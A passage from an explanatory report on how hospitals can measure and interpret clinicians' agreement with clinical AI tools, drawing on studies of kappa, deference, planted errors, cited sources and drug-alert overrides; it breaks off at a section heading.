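Suppose the clinician and the AI each answer yes in a fifth of the 1,000 cases. Chance agreement is then 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68%. Kappa is 0.78 for A, 0.80 for B and 1.00 for C, which puts the clinicians in the same order as their agreement rates. Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. A's 93% agreement would give a kappa of 0.86 if half the answers were yes and 0.61 if a tenth were, so hospitals with different patients cannot easily compare their kappas.

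Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but a clinician who copies the AI is not agreeing by chance, so copying raises kappa. In the same example, the clinicians' first judgements had a kappa of 0.31 with the AI output. A's kappa rose to 0.78 after A saw the output, and 30 of A's switches were from a right answer to a wrong one. Kappa is a good measure of how consistently two people classify the same cases when neither sees the other's answer, but if one of them has seen it, a high kappa may show only that the answer was persuasive.

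A study of antibiotic advice has this weakness. Gómez de la Torre, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning*, surveyed 65 specialist physicians about OneChoice, which recommends treatment for bacterial infections of the blood. The physicians completed 90 evaluations of written cases based on real patients, and their choice matched the recommendation in 79 (87.8%, kappa 0.76). The researchers concluded that this reflected "accurate alignment rather than random agreement".

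The physicians, however, received the laboratory results and the OneChoice recommendation together, and the study describes no step in which they chose a treatment first. The kappa value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the agreement, but the recommendation may still have influenced the physicians' choices. They reported an AI-guided change of treatment in 62 of the 90 evaluations, so at least 51 of the 79 agreements involved such a change. Those changes may have been good, but the study had no reference standard for the right treatment, so its data don't support the word "accurate".

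Infectious disease specialists agreed with OneChoice in two of six evaluations, and other physicians agreed in 77 of 84. Gómez de la Torre and colleagues attribute the specialists' low rate to their expertise and suggest that the tool may be especially valuable to other physicians. But those physicians may have agreed more often because they didn't know enough to see what was wrong with some of the recommendations. Six evaluations by specialists are too few to tell which explanation is right. Several of the researchers also work for the company that makes OneChoice.

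Comparing agreement with and without the tool can help show whether it influences decisions. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* lists a study of OncoDoc2, a guideline-based program for breast cancer. Treatment teams' decisions matched the program's in 72.9% of cases without it and 93.4% with it. If the cases were comparable, about 20 percentage points of the agreement came from using the program. Since the program follows guidelines, the change may well have improved decisions, but the two rates alone are not enough to confirm that.

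### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Even when clinicians decide without seeing the AI output, a match does not prove that the decision was right. *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020) describes a scenario in which the oncologists and Watson choose the same inferior treatment, the agreement falsely reassures the oncologists, and the developers conclude that the software must be right. Clinicians and software can make the same mistakes because developers often build such software from the guidelines and expert opinions that clinicians already follow.

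*Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) came close to measuring how often this happens. The study paired 313 Watson options with treatments that doctors at a hospital in Bangkok had chosen without seeing Watson's advice. The treatments were identical in 166 pairs. A panel of oncologists judged the other 147 pairs without knowing the source of each treatment, and found both treatments unacceptable in 28. In one of these, a case of rectal cancer, both treatments were out of date.

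The panel never reviewed the 166 identical pairs. If a doctor and Watson had chosen the same outdated treatment, the study would have counted it as a success. The count of 28 probably overstates how many decisions were unacceptable at the time, because the panel met in 2019 and judged treatments from 2017 and 2018 against the hospital's own practice. Still, in nearly a fifth of the pairs the panel examined, neither the doctor's choice nor Watson's was acceptable, so it is hard to assume that every identical pair was sound.

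Low agreement is just as ambiguous. When Denmark's leading hospital tried Watson on 31 virtual patients, only about a third of its suggestions matched Danish practice. The Danish oncologists blamed Watson's reliance on American guidelines and studies, which they considered weaker than their own. They may have been right, but Tupasela and Di Nucci point out that a hospital would also see low agreement if the software recommended better treatments than its doctors did.

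A tool that is right in most cases can also be dangerous in the rest. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) summarises an investigation by the medical news site STAT, which obtained documents describing "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* (2018), IBM executives knew of the problem. IBM called the account inaccurate and out of date, and Morris notes that no patients came to harm. The criticisms dated from about 2016, the year Watson processed the Bengaluru cases. They are compatible with 93% agreement, because the rate counts a dangerous recommendation the same as a trivial difference.

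### A trial that hid the suggestions

Researchers can separate the AI's influence on clinicians from mistakes the two share by generating AI output for every case but showing it in only some. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used this design with 13 family physicians in Spain. Each physician held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. The consultations drew on 40 cases that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty.

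An AI assistant followed each conversation and suggested diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. Random assignment determined whether the physician saw these suggestions, which were visible in 140 consultations and hidden in the other 120. The physicians could not use any other diagnostic aid. They submitted up to three diagnoses. Three other family physicians, who did not know whether the suggestions had been visible, checked both the physicians' diagnoses and the AI's suggestions against the known answer.

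| | AI visible | AI hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis matched the AI's suggestion | 102 of 140 (72.9%) | 66 of 120 (55.0%) |
| Matched when the AI was right | 73 of 89 (82.0%) | 47 of 73 (64.4%) |
| Matched when the AI was wrong | 29 of 51 (56.9%) | 19 of 47 (40.4%) |
| First diagnosis was right | 79 of 140 (56.4%) | 61 of 120 (50.8%) |
| One of up to three diagnoses was right | 105 of 140 (75.0%) | 78 of 120 (65.0%) |

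Physicians who could see the AI assistant were more likely to include the right diagnosis among their three, a statistically significant difference. But agreement with the AI on the first diagnosis rose by 18 points, while the accuracy of the first diagnosis rose by less than six, a gain that could be due to chance. Agreement also rose about as much when the AI was wrong (16.5 points) as when it was right (17.6 points). This looks more like a general pull towards the AI's answer than an ability to pick out its good suggestions, although the numbers are small.

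Physicians who saw the AI's suggestions made the same mistakes as the AI 57% of the time, compared with 40% for the hidden group, who saw no suggestions. At the hidden group's rate, about 21 of the 29 shared errors in the visible group would have occurred anyway, which leaves about eight that the suggestions may have caused. Without the hidden group, all 29 would seem to be mistakes adopted from the AI, and the over-reliance rate from the previous section would include all 29.

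Some of the overlap probably arose because the AI's only information about the patient came from the conversation, which the physician led. If the physician didn't ask an important question, neither of them had the answer.

After adjusting for differences between physicians and cases, Cusacovich and colleagues estimated that visible suggestions doubled the odds of a shared error (odds ratio 2.08). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.89 to 5.19, where 1 means no effect. The adjusted difference was 17.0 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to +36.8, so the data fit anything from slightly fewer shared errors to many more. This uncertainty is not evidence that the suggestions were harmless, because only 98 consultations involved a wrong suggestion. A trial would need roughly 140 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, and more if, as here, each physician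 contributed several consultations.

Random assignment made the two groups comparable overall, but the consultations in which the AI was wrong may still have differed between them. Visible prompts could change what the physician asked, and therefore which consultations ended with a wrong suggestion. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an older model, so its error rate may not apply to current tools. The design is still the best in this section, and a hospital could copy it by logging AI output for a few weeks before showing it to anyone. The agreement rate from those weeks would measure how often staff and the AI agree when the AI can't influence staff.

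### What the agreement rate is good for

The agreement rate is easy to measure and available immediately. A sudden change in it can alert a hospital to a fault the same week, long before any reference-standard results come in.

Suppose a new scanner makes the AI wrong in 200 more of the 1,000 cases, all from the 740 that both the AI and the clinician used to get right. The AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. If clinicians otherwise behave as before, the agreement rate drops from 93.6% to 77.6% for B and from 93.0% to 83.0% for A, but stays at 100% for C. A falling agreement rate therefore gives the clearest warning with B, who is best at spotting errors, and no warning with C, who follows every recommendation. Planted errors (cases where the AI's output is known to be wrong) are a better test of whether clinicians would notice the AI's mistakes.

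Penda's "left in red" rate, the share of visits that end with an unresolved red alert, served as this kind of signal. Korom and colleagues report that seeing the alerts made little difference to the rate in the first month, so Penda reviewed the alerts, found them generally good, and looked for other explanations. Its staff had discovered by watching clinicians at work that the system had slowed down under heavy use, so advice often arrived too late. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. The rate gave Penda a reason to investigate, but staff could not have identified either cause from the rate alone.

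The agreement rate can also change when nothing has gone wrong. In the studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled, doctors agreed with Watson on 90.6% of breast cancers at stages I to III and 81.8% at stage IV, so a month with more stage IV cancers would lower a hospital's rate. Software updates can also change it. Tupasela and Di Nucci complain that many Watson studies did not report which version they tested, which makes their results hard to compare. A hospital should at least record the software version and the mix of cases alongside the rate.

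The rate becomes less reliable once staff have a reason to raise it. Penda sent clinicians their individual rates, showed them how they ranked against their colleagues, and recognised those who used the tool well. This was a reasonable response to clinicians not reading good advice. But in the later trial by Agweyu and colleagues, the expert panel considered 42 of 1,000 red-alert outputs unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and a clinician who wants a better ranking has a reason to follow those as well.

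## Telling informed agreement from deference

A clinician shows informed agreement when they accept an AI output after weighing evidence that could have led them to reject it. They are deferring if they accept it because the AI produced it, without weighing that evidence. The hospital's records look the same in both cases. Checking decisions against a reference standard cannot separate the two either, because a clinician who defers to a good AI is usually right.

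A clinician's agreement with an AI output is informed, rather than deferential, if they would have rejected the same output when the patient's findings contradicted it. The output has to stay fixed in this comparison because a different scan would probably have changed the AI's answer. A clinician who copies every output would then have changed their answer too, and would look responsive to the evidence.

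Agreement can pass this test for some errors but not others. An endocrinologist might notice that the AI has flagged a blood vessel instead of a nodule, yet miss that it has mistaken a harmless cyst for a solid lump. A hospital should therefore check whether its clinicians would catch the errors its AI tends to make.

### Three endocrinologists who agree

Suppose the AI flags the 18 mm thyroid nodule from the earlier example as highly suspicious and cites the 10 mm biopsy threshold in the EU-TIRADS guideline. Three endocrinologists see this output, and all order the biopsy.

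One endocrinologist studied the ultrasound images before opening the AI output, judged the nodule suspicious, and then found that the AI agreed. If the images had shown a benign cyst, this endocrinologist would have first called it a cyst. But the AI's flag would then have contradicted that reading, and people often defer when contradicted, as participants did in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment. The agreement is informed only if the endocrinologist would have kept to their own reading, which judging first makes possible but does not guarantee.

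Another endocrinologist, the citation checker, opened the guideline, confirmed that it recommends a biopsy for such nodules, and agreed. This check would have exposed an invented passage or a misquoted threshold. But it couldn't show whether the AI had described the nodule correctly, because the passage would have read the same if the nodule had been a cyst. The citation checker was informed about the guideline but deferred to the AI about the nodule, which the decision depended on.

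The third, the policy follower, knows that the AI has been right about such nodules more often than they have, and accepts every flag. They would have done so whatever the images showed, so this is plainly deference, but that doesn't settle whether it is a mistake.

### When following the AI is a reasonable policy

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the case for the policy follower before arguing against it. The case comes from an older philosophical debate about how far to trust human experts. If an authority reliably outperforms you, you are most likely to be right by adopting its answer in place of your own. Adjusting that answer to fit your own view will, on average, make it worse. Lange calls this view AI preemptionism because the AI output replaces the user's own reasons rather than adding to them.

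Of the invented clinicians from the earlier sections, A would have done better by always deferring to the AI, but B, who was better at spotting its errors, would have done worse. The argument for always deferring therefore works for clinicians who cannot tell when the AI is wrong, and a clinician may not know whether they can.

Lange has three objections. The first is that even a very reliable AI can lack evidence the user has. Because its reasoning is hidden and its record is good, users may assume it has already accounted for their evidence. For example, an ultrasound AI may analyse one frozen image, while the endocrinologist has watched the whole scan and knows the patient's history.

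Lange also argues that AI systems give few signs that something has gone wrong, whereas a human expert may hesitate or contradict themselves, giving others a reason to reconsider their trust. This objection is weaker for language models, which can write out reasons and express doubt, although a fluent reason may also reassure people who ought to be suspicious. Finally, a doctor who abandons their own reasoning for an unexplained verdict does not understand the resulting diagnosis. This is a problem even when the diagnosis is right, because the doctor may have to explain it to the patient or notice later that it no longer fits.

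Lange's alternative is to treat the AI output as one weighty reason among others. The user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference if:

- the question lies outside the area in which the AI has been validated
- there is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same error
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees
- the user has evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider

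This rule usually leads to the same decision as always following the AI, but it requires clinicians to examine the patient or the images, because they can't otherwise tell whether they have evidence the AI missed. A clinician who applied the rule conscientiously would still miss subtle errors but would reject a flag on an obvious cyst, so their agreement would be partly informed. However, the examination takes up much of the time that deference was supposed to save.

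Lange accepts that the rule is demanding and that few current systems are reliable enough to justify deference under it. Narrow imaging tools that have passed rigorous clinical tests come closest. Lange also expects the rule to keep doctors involved and so protect their skills, but offers no data on this.

A hospital could reasonably let staff defer to a well-tested tool on some questions. It should not then count their agreement as a second check on the AI, because agreement from someone who is deferring adds no information about whether the output was right.

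### Confirming a plan and adopting one

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that knowing whether a clinician took up the AI's plan or already had the same one is not enough to tell deference from informed agreement. In the study, 25 fellows (doctors in the last stage of specialist training) thought aloud while planning treatment for four complicated intensive-care patients with sepsis. Each fellow had an AI display for three of the four patients, and the displays ranged from risk scores to direct recommendations.

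The researchers called agreement "confirmation" when the doctor already had an assessment or plan and the AI matched it, and "acceptance" when the doctor had no plan yet and adopted the AI's. (Elsewhere in this report, acceptance covers both.) Confirmation was more common, and it usually left the plan unchanged and made the doctor more confident in it. Doctors rarely adopted a plan that conflicted with their first assessment, and did so only after a surprising output had led them to reassess the patient.

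Adopting the AI's plan was not always a sign of deference. All six doctors who saw a recommendation to wean one patient off a second blood-pressure drug followed it. But most doctors who assessed this patient with other displays, or with none, were considering similar plans, so the six might well have reached that plan themselves.

The AI could also change a decision that the doctor then reasoned through. Several displays for the same patient mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw such a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine prescribed them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. One doctor said they would not necessarily have thought of diuretics, then justified them by citing the patient's fluid balance and worsening breathing. The AI influenced this decision, but the doctor's agreement was informed, because different findings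 would have ruled the drugs out. A hospital that measures only whether the AI changed a decision will mistake this kind of informed agreement for deference.

### What each test would show

Hospitals cannot rerun a case with different evidence and the same AI output, so they have to use indirect tests. The table gives the expected results for the three endocrinologists.

| Test | Judged first | Citation checker | Policy follower |
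|---|---|---|---|
| First judgement, recorded before the flag appears | A considered reading of the images | Possibly a quick guess | Possibly a quick guess |
| Planted error: the same flag on a clear cyst | Rejects it, unless the flag changes their mind | Accepts it, because the guideline passage is genuine | Accepts it |
| Time spent and records opened | Mostly on the images | Mostly on the guideline | Very little |
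| Stated reason for agreeing | Features of the nodule | The guideline threshold | The AI's accuracy, or a reason copied from its output |

### Recording a first judgement

If clinicians record an answer before they see the AI output, the hospital can identify the cases where they reached the same conclusion without help. Only this one of the four tests directly separates cases where the AI confirmed a clinician's answer from cases where the clinician adopted the AI's.

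When clinicians have to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, those who know it is coming may enter a quick guess, and a guess that happens to match looks like a considered judgement. A match also doesn't show what the clinician would have done if the AI had disagreed. Relative self-reliance (RSR), the share of correct first answers that clinicians keep when the AI's advice is wrong, gives an estimate of this from other cases.

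When the final answer differs from the first, the record does not show why. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the trial with 70 physicians. It reports that 14 of the 43 physicians who answered first pasted the required text into the AI but never discussed the case with it. All 14 still changed something in their answers after reading its analysis. They may have read it carefully and learned from it, or they may have copied it.

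The first judgement can also bias the AI's analysis, because physicians in this trial pasted in their answers along with the case. To measure this bias, Everett and colleagues took a random sample of 58 cases, half from each group, and compared the model's analysis with diagnoses that physicians had made on their own. The model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases where its input included them, and in 3% of matched cases where it did not. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

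The sample was small and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, but the difference in diagnoses is too large to dismiss, and it means that in many of the apparent confirmations the AI was repeating the physician's own answer. Yet 97% of the physicians who answered first said that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. A hospital can avoid this problem by having the AI produce its output before it receives the clinician's answer.

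Physicians who answered before seeing the AI output scored about the same overall as those who saw it from the start. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, those who saw it from the start scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Among those who answered first, scores on these items rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. The trial used written cases, and we cannot tell from the average scores whether the physicians who benefited had weighed the advice or simply trusted it.

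### Why checking a source can still end in error

Many AI tools now cite sources so that clinicians can check their answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how 46 physicians working in dermatology across 21 countries used such citations. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

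For each question, the physician first answered alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a language model system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. The physician marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right. They could then keep or change their own answer.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. RAIR, the share of their errors that they corrected when the AI was right, was 64.3%. RSR, the share of their right answers that they kept when the AI was wrong, was 64.6%, which suggests that they resisted the AI's errors about two times in three. These results differ depending on whether the physician thought at least one citation supported the AI.

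| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician first wrong: moved to the right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| AI wrong, physician first right: kept the right answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no citation did. They were weighing the apparent quality of the AI's evidence rather than deferring blindly, but that evidence could be misleading.

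Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. The AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians saw a supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the rest. Trusting answers that appeared to be supported was therefore reasonable on average, but apparent support failed as a sign of correctness in the cases where a human check was most needed.

Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the evidence that makes the answer correct. The same is true in the thyroid example, where the guideline recommends a biopsy for a high-risk nodule of 18 mm but contains no evidence about whether this nodule is high-risk. A reader who finds that the passage is genuine, relevant and accurately quoted can easily feel they have checked the answer.

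The AI also selects the passages, so a clinician who reads only those may never see a paragraph that favours a different answer. The physicians in this study were told not to consult other sources. An independent check would start from the patient's findings or from a source the clinician chose.

The RSR figures come from very few decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it. Because they do not overlap, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the gap's true size is uncertain. Its cause is also unclear, because physicians rated the citations after seeing the AI's answer. Those who already doubted their own answer may have been more willing to see support for the AI's. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only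 match the topic. Their study had no group without citations, and it used exam-style questions, where physicians cannot go back and examine the patient.

Switches from a right answer to a wrong one can be rare in a trial even if clinicians give way to the AI in a large share of the cases where only they are right. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that clinicians rarely abandoned a right answer after seeing the AI's. But they had few right answers to lose, since clinicians without AI included the correct diagnosis among their top three in only 37.2% of cases, compared with 57.5% for clinicians with it. The AI alone scored 77.1%, which further limits the number of cases where only the clinician was right.

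### Planted errors

Planting an error in the AI's output comes closest to testing whether clinicians would still agree with the AI if it were wrong. The clinician receives a usual-looking recommendation that the evidence in the case contradicts. A clinician who accepts it has either deferred to the AI or misread the evidence.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an online study in which 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 short cases. The AI's recommendation was deliberately wrong in 11 of them. Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and 568 of 680 right ones (84%), so they could tell the two apart to some extent. They also reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for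 other factors. Participants could evidently have some doubt about a recommendation and still accept it.

These rates are weak evidence of what would happen in a clinic. Participants learned after each case whether the AI had been right, and they won or lost points accordingly. The AI was wrong half the time, which gave them good reason to be suspicious. Staff who see one error in 50 outputs might catch a smaller share of the errors. On the other hand, most participants were nurses, who may have had less practice in diagnosis than a physician using such a tool. Some probably accepted wrong advice because they lacked the knowledge to reject it.

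A hospital can distinguish lack of knowledge from deference by giving the same cases to similar clinicians without the AI output. If nearly all of them get a case right, but half of the clinicians who see an incorrect AI output get it wrong, the output caused most of the errors. Without this comparison, the hospital may respond to a failed test by telling clinicians to be more sceptical when they need training in the disease.

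Passing the test is also limited evidence. A clinician who catches only three in four planted errors on average would still catch ten out of ten about once in 18 attempts. The result applies only to errors like the planted ones, and staff who know a test is under way may look harder than usual. Planting errors among live cases is dangerous, so a hospital would do better to use old cases whose outcomes it already knows.

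### When outcomes contradict the AI

Planted errors usually test a single decision, but *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice over many patients that an AI was wrong. In two experiments with 223 physicians in total, each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

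In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
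|---|---|---|
| Treated, "high sensitivity" label | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "low sensitivity" label | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The labels shaped both what the physicians did and what they believed afterwards, even though they had seen every outcome. In the first experiment, the physicians rated the AI's reliability 3.65 out of 5 on average, and those who rated it higher did not follow its labels noticeably more than the others. Asking physicians how much they trust an AI is therefore a poor way to find out how much it influences them.

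The physicians' choices made the labels in the first experiment look right. At the published rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the other 30, because more patients with that label received a drug that worked. To discover the error, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group. The physicians also left only about three of the patients labelled highly sensitive untreated, which is too few to show how such patients would do without the drug.

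Physicians had less excuse for their mistake in the second experiment. On average, they left about 19 of the 30 low-sensitivity patients untreated and could see that most recovered anyway, yet they rated the drug as moderately effective for this group. People often make such mistakes when judging cause and effect, with or without AI. No physicians in the study saw patients without labels or with labels from another source, so it cannot show that an AI label is more misleading than any other.

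Vinas and colleagues concede that some of this behaviour may have been reasonable deference. The physicians knew nothing about the invented disease, had no information about the patients beyond the label, and may have assumed that someone had already tested the AI, so following the label at first was sensible. Still believing it after 60 outcomes is harder to defend, because the physicians were asked what those outcomes had shown. The setting was artificial, but the error would be even harder to notice in a real clinic, where outcomes arrive late and patients differ in many ways. A hospital should compare outcomes across many clinicians, since individual doctors are unlikely to discover a faulty classification from their own patients.

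### Time spent and records opened

Hospital software can log when a clinician opened an image, how long it stayed on the screen and which notes they read. These process traces require no extra work from the clinician, but they don't show whether the clinician weighed the evidence.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight in a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software. Perceived oversight is how carefully people think they checked, behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check, and effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the fault. For a clinician, the equivalents would be their confidence, the records they opened, and whether they caught a planted error.

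Two of each participant's six tasks contained a fault that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of these 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants' own sense of their oversight therefore gave little warning that they had missed a fault.

Behaviour was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though part of that gap may be the time they took to repair the fault after finding it. On the tasks where they dealt with the fault, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. The amount of typing and cursor movement did not distinguish success from failure, and neither eye movements nor pulse did so reliably. A log that counts clicks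 could therefore rate a busy but superficial check above a careful one.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative when compared with their own ratings on another task than with other people's ratings. The sixteen participants who fixed one hidden fault and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they succeeded. Differences between people's ratings did not correspond to how much they had checked. If this holds in medicine, a radiologist who starts spending half their usual time on flagged scans deserves attention, while one who has always been faster than colleagues may not.

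The time a clinician spends on a case is weak evidence of whether they deferred. An experienced radiologist may recognise a harmless finding in seconds, and in Everett and colleagues' trial, the physicians who saw the AI output first were slightly faster than those who answered first but scored no lower. A long time may only mean that the image stayed open during a telephone call. Traces are most useful for ruling out informed agreement. If the endocrinologist neither performed the scan nor opened the images, they cannot have weighed what the images showed.

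### Asking why the clinician agreed

A hospital can also ask clinicians to state why they agreed. A reason such as "solid, with an irregular edge" at least suggests that the clinician looked at the nodule, while "flagged as high risk" does not.

But people can construct a reason after they have decided. Sivaraman and colleagues saw doctors respond to surprising recommendations by thinking of new justifications for following the AI. Some of these may have been real insights and others rationalisations, and a listener could not tell which from the doctor's words alone. In many other cases, doctors agreed with the AI afterwards but denied that it had influenced them. They may have been right, but nobody could check because they had not committed to a plan before the AI output was available.

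Written AI explanations make it harder to tell informed agreement from deference because clinicians can copy the reasons they give. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin et al., 2026) cites an earlier study in which AI explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. A clinician's reason is better evidence of informed agreement when it includes something about the patient that the AI output did not.

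Asking what finding would have led the clinician to reject the output, and whether they looked for it, may reveal more. The policy follower would have no honest answer, and the citation checker could name only a fault in the citation. The endocrinologist who judged first might say that a thin, smooth wall around clear fluid would have changed their mind. That answer could still be made up, but a reviewer can test it by checking whether the images were good enough to show such a wall, and by later giving the same endocrinologist a flagged nodule that clearly has one.

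## Overrides and the reasons clinicians record for them

Hospitals seldom ask clinicians why they agreed with a piece of software, but many have long asked them why they overrode it. Most of the resulting records concern drug alerts, which follow fixed rules, such as warning a doctor that two medicines interact. The override rate is the share of outputs that clinicians override. To interpret it, a hospital needs answers to three separate questions about each override:

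- Was the output wrong?
- Was it right but useless for this patient?
- Did the clinician make a mistake in overriding it?

In a children's intensive care unit, routine respiratory treatments set off about 15% of sepsis alerts, according to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* (2024). Other alerts were correct but appeared too late to help, after staff had already identified severe sepsis. A nurse who closes either kind of alert raises the override rate as much as one who dismisses a correct early warning.

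In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022), two pharmacists reviewed 307 overridden alerts from two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. They judged whether each alert had fired according to its rule and, separately, whether the doctor was right to override it for that patient.

| Alert | Override rate, all alerts of this type | Followed its rule (sample) | Appropriate override (sample) |
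|---|---|---|---|
| Switch from injection to oral drug | 97.8% | 11 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Egg allergy | 64.2% | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| New drug allergy | 49.3% | 32 of 37 | 16 of 37 |

Doctors overrode nearly every suggestion to switch to an oral drug, and the pharmacists agreed with every override. Doctors overrode new drug allergy alerts half as often, but more than half of those overrides were mistakes. A hospital that investigated only the type of alert with the highest override rate would have missed these mistakes.

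In the sample of 307 overrides, 246 alerts followed their rule and 244 overrides were appropriate. In at least 183 cases (246 + 244 − 307), or about 60% of the sample, the alert therefore worked as designed and the doctor was still right to override it. These shares do not describe all 4.2 million overrides at the two hospitals, because the sample contained similar numbers of most alert types, whereas warnings about duplicate drugs made up 80% of all alerts.

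### How often drug-alert overrides are appropriate

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. That share ranged from 63.4% to 100% for drug-allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts. The range for interaction alerts is so wide that we can infer almost nothing from an override alone about whether the doctor was wrong.

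Some of this variation comes from the alerts and some from the reviewers' standards. Poly and colleagues list two studies of interaction alerts in American outpatient care between 2009 and 2011, both with override rates of about 60%. Reviewers considered 68% of the overrides appropriate in one study and 12% in the other. The studies share a researcher, Karen Nanji, and seem to draw on the same hospital group's alerts. The reviewers probably defined "appropriate" differently, since differences in doctors' behaviour are unlikely to explain the gap.

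### Judging an override from the chart

The higher figure comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013), which studied 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The hospital group had already removed many unimportant interaction alerts. The researchers chose the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and randomly selected eight overrides from each, for a total of 496.

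A physician and a pharmacist screened the drug pairs against published evidence. They counted an override as inappropriate if the two drugs together raised the risk of certain serious harms, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. By these criteria, 158 overrides (32%) were inappropriate. A pharmacist then read the charts for the other 338 overrides, starting from the date of the alert, to see whether the clinicians had done what they said they would. A physician independently reviewed 80 of those charts, and a third reviewer helped resolve disagreements.

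The two reviewers agreed closely (kappa 0.84), and Poly and colleagues report values between 0.79 and 0.97 across their studies. Physicians who looked for errors in Penda's primary care visits agreed far less often. Drug-alert reviewers probably agree more because they answer narrower questions, such as whether the clinician ordered a blood test within three weeks. High agreement shows that the criteria are clear, but the criteria may still be wrong for a particular patient. For example, two reviewers who reject a drug pair for everyone will agree perfectly, even about a patient for whom every alternative has failed.

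Hindsight can also bias reviewers. They may see an override as careless if they know the patient later bled, or excuse it if they know the patient did well. Having two reviewers does not solve this, because both may be biased in the same direction. A hospital can reduce the problem by showing reviewers only what was in the chart at the time of the override and revealing the outcome after they record a verdict.

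Even the patient's outcome may not show whether the clinician or the AI was right. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which proposes training clinical AI on overrides, notes that a patient hospitalized after an override might have been hospitalized even if the clinician had accepted the advice. It recommends statistical methods that adjust for differences between patients whose clinicians accepted the advice and those whose clinicians did not.

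### Promises to monitor the patient

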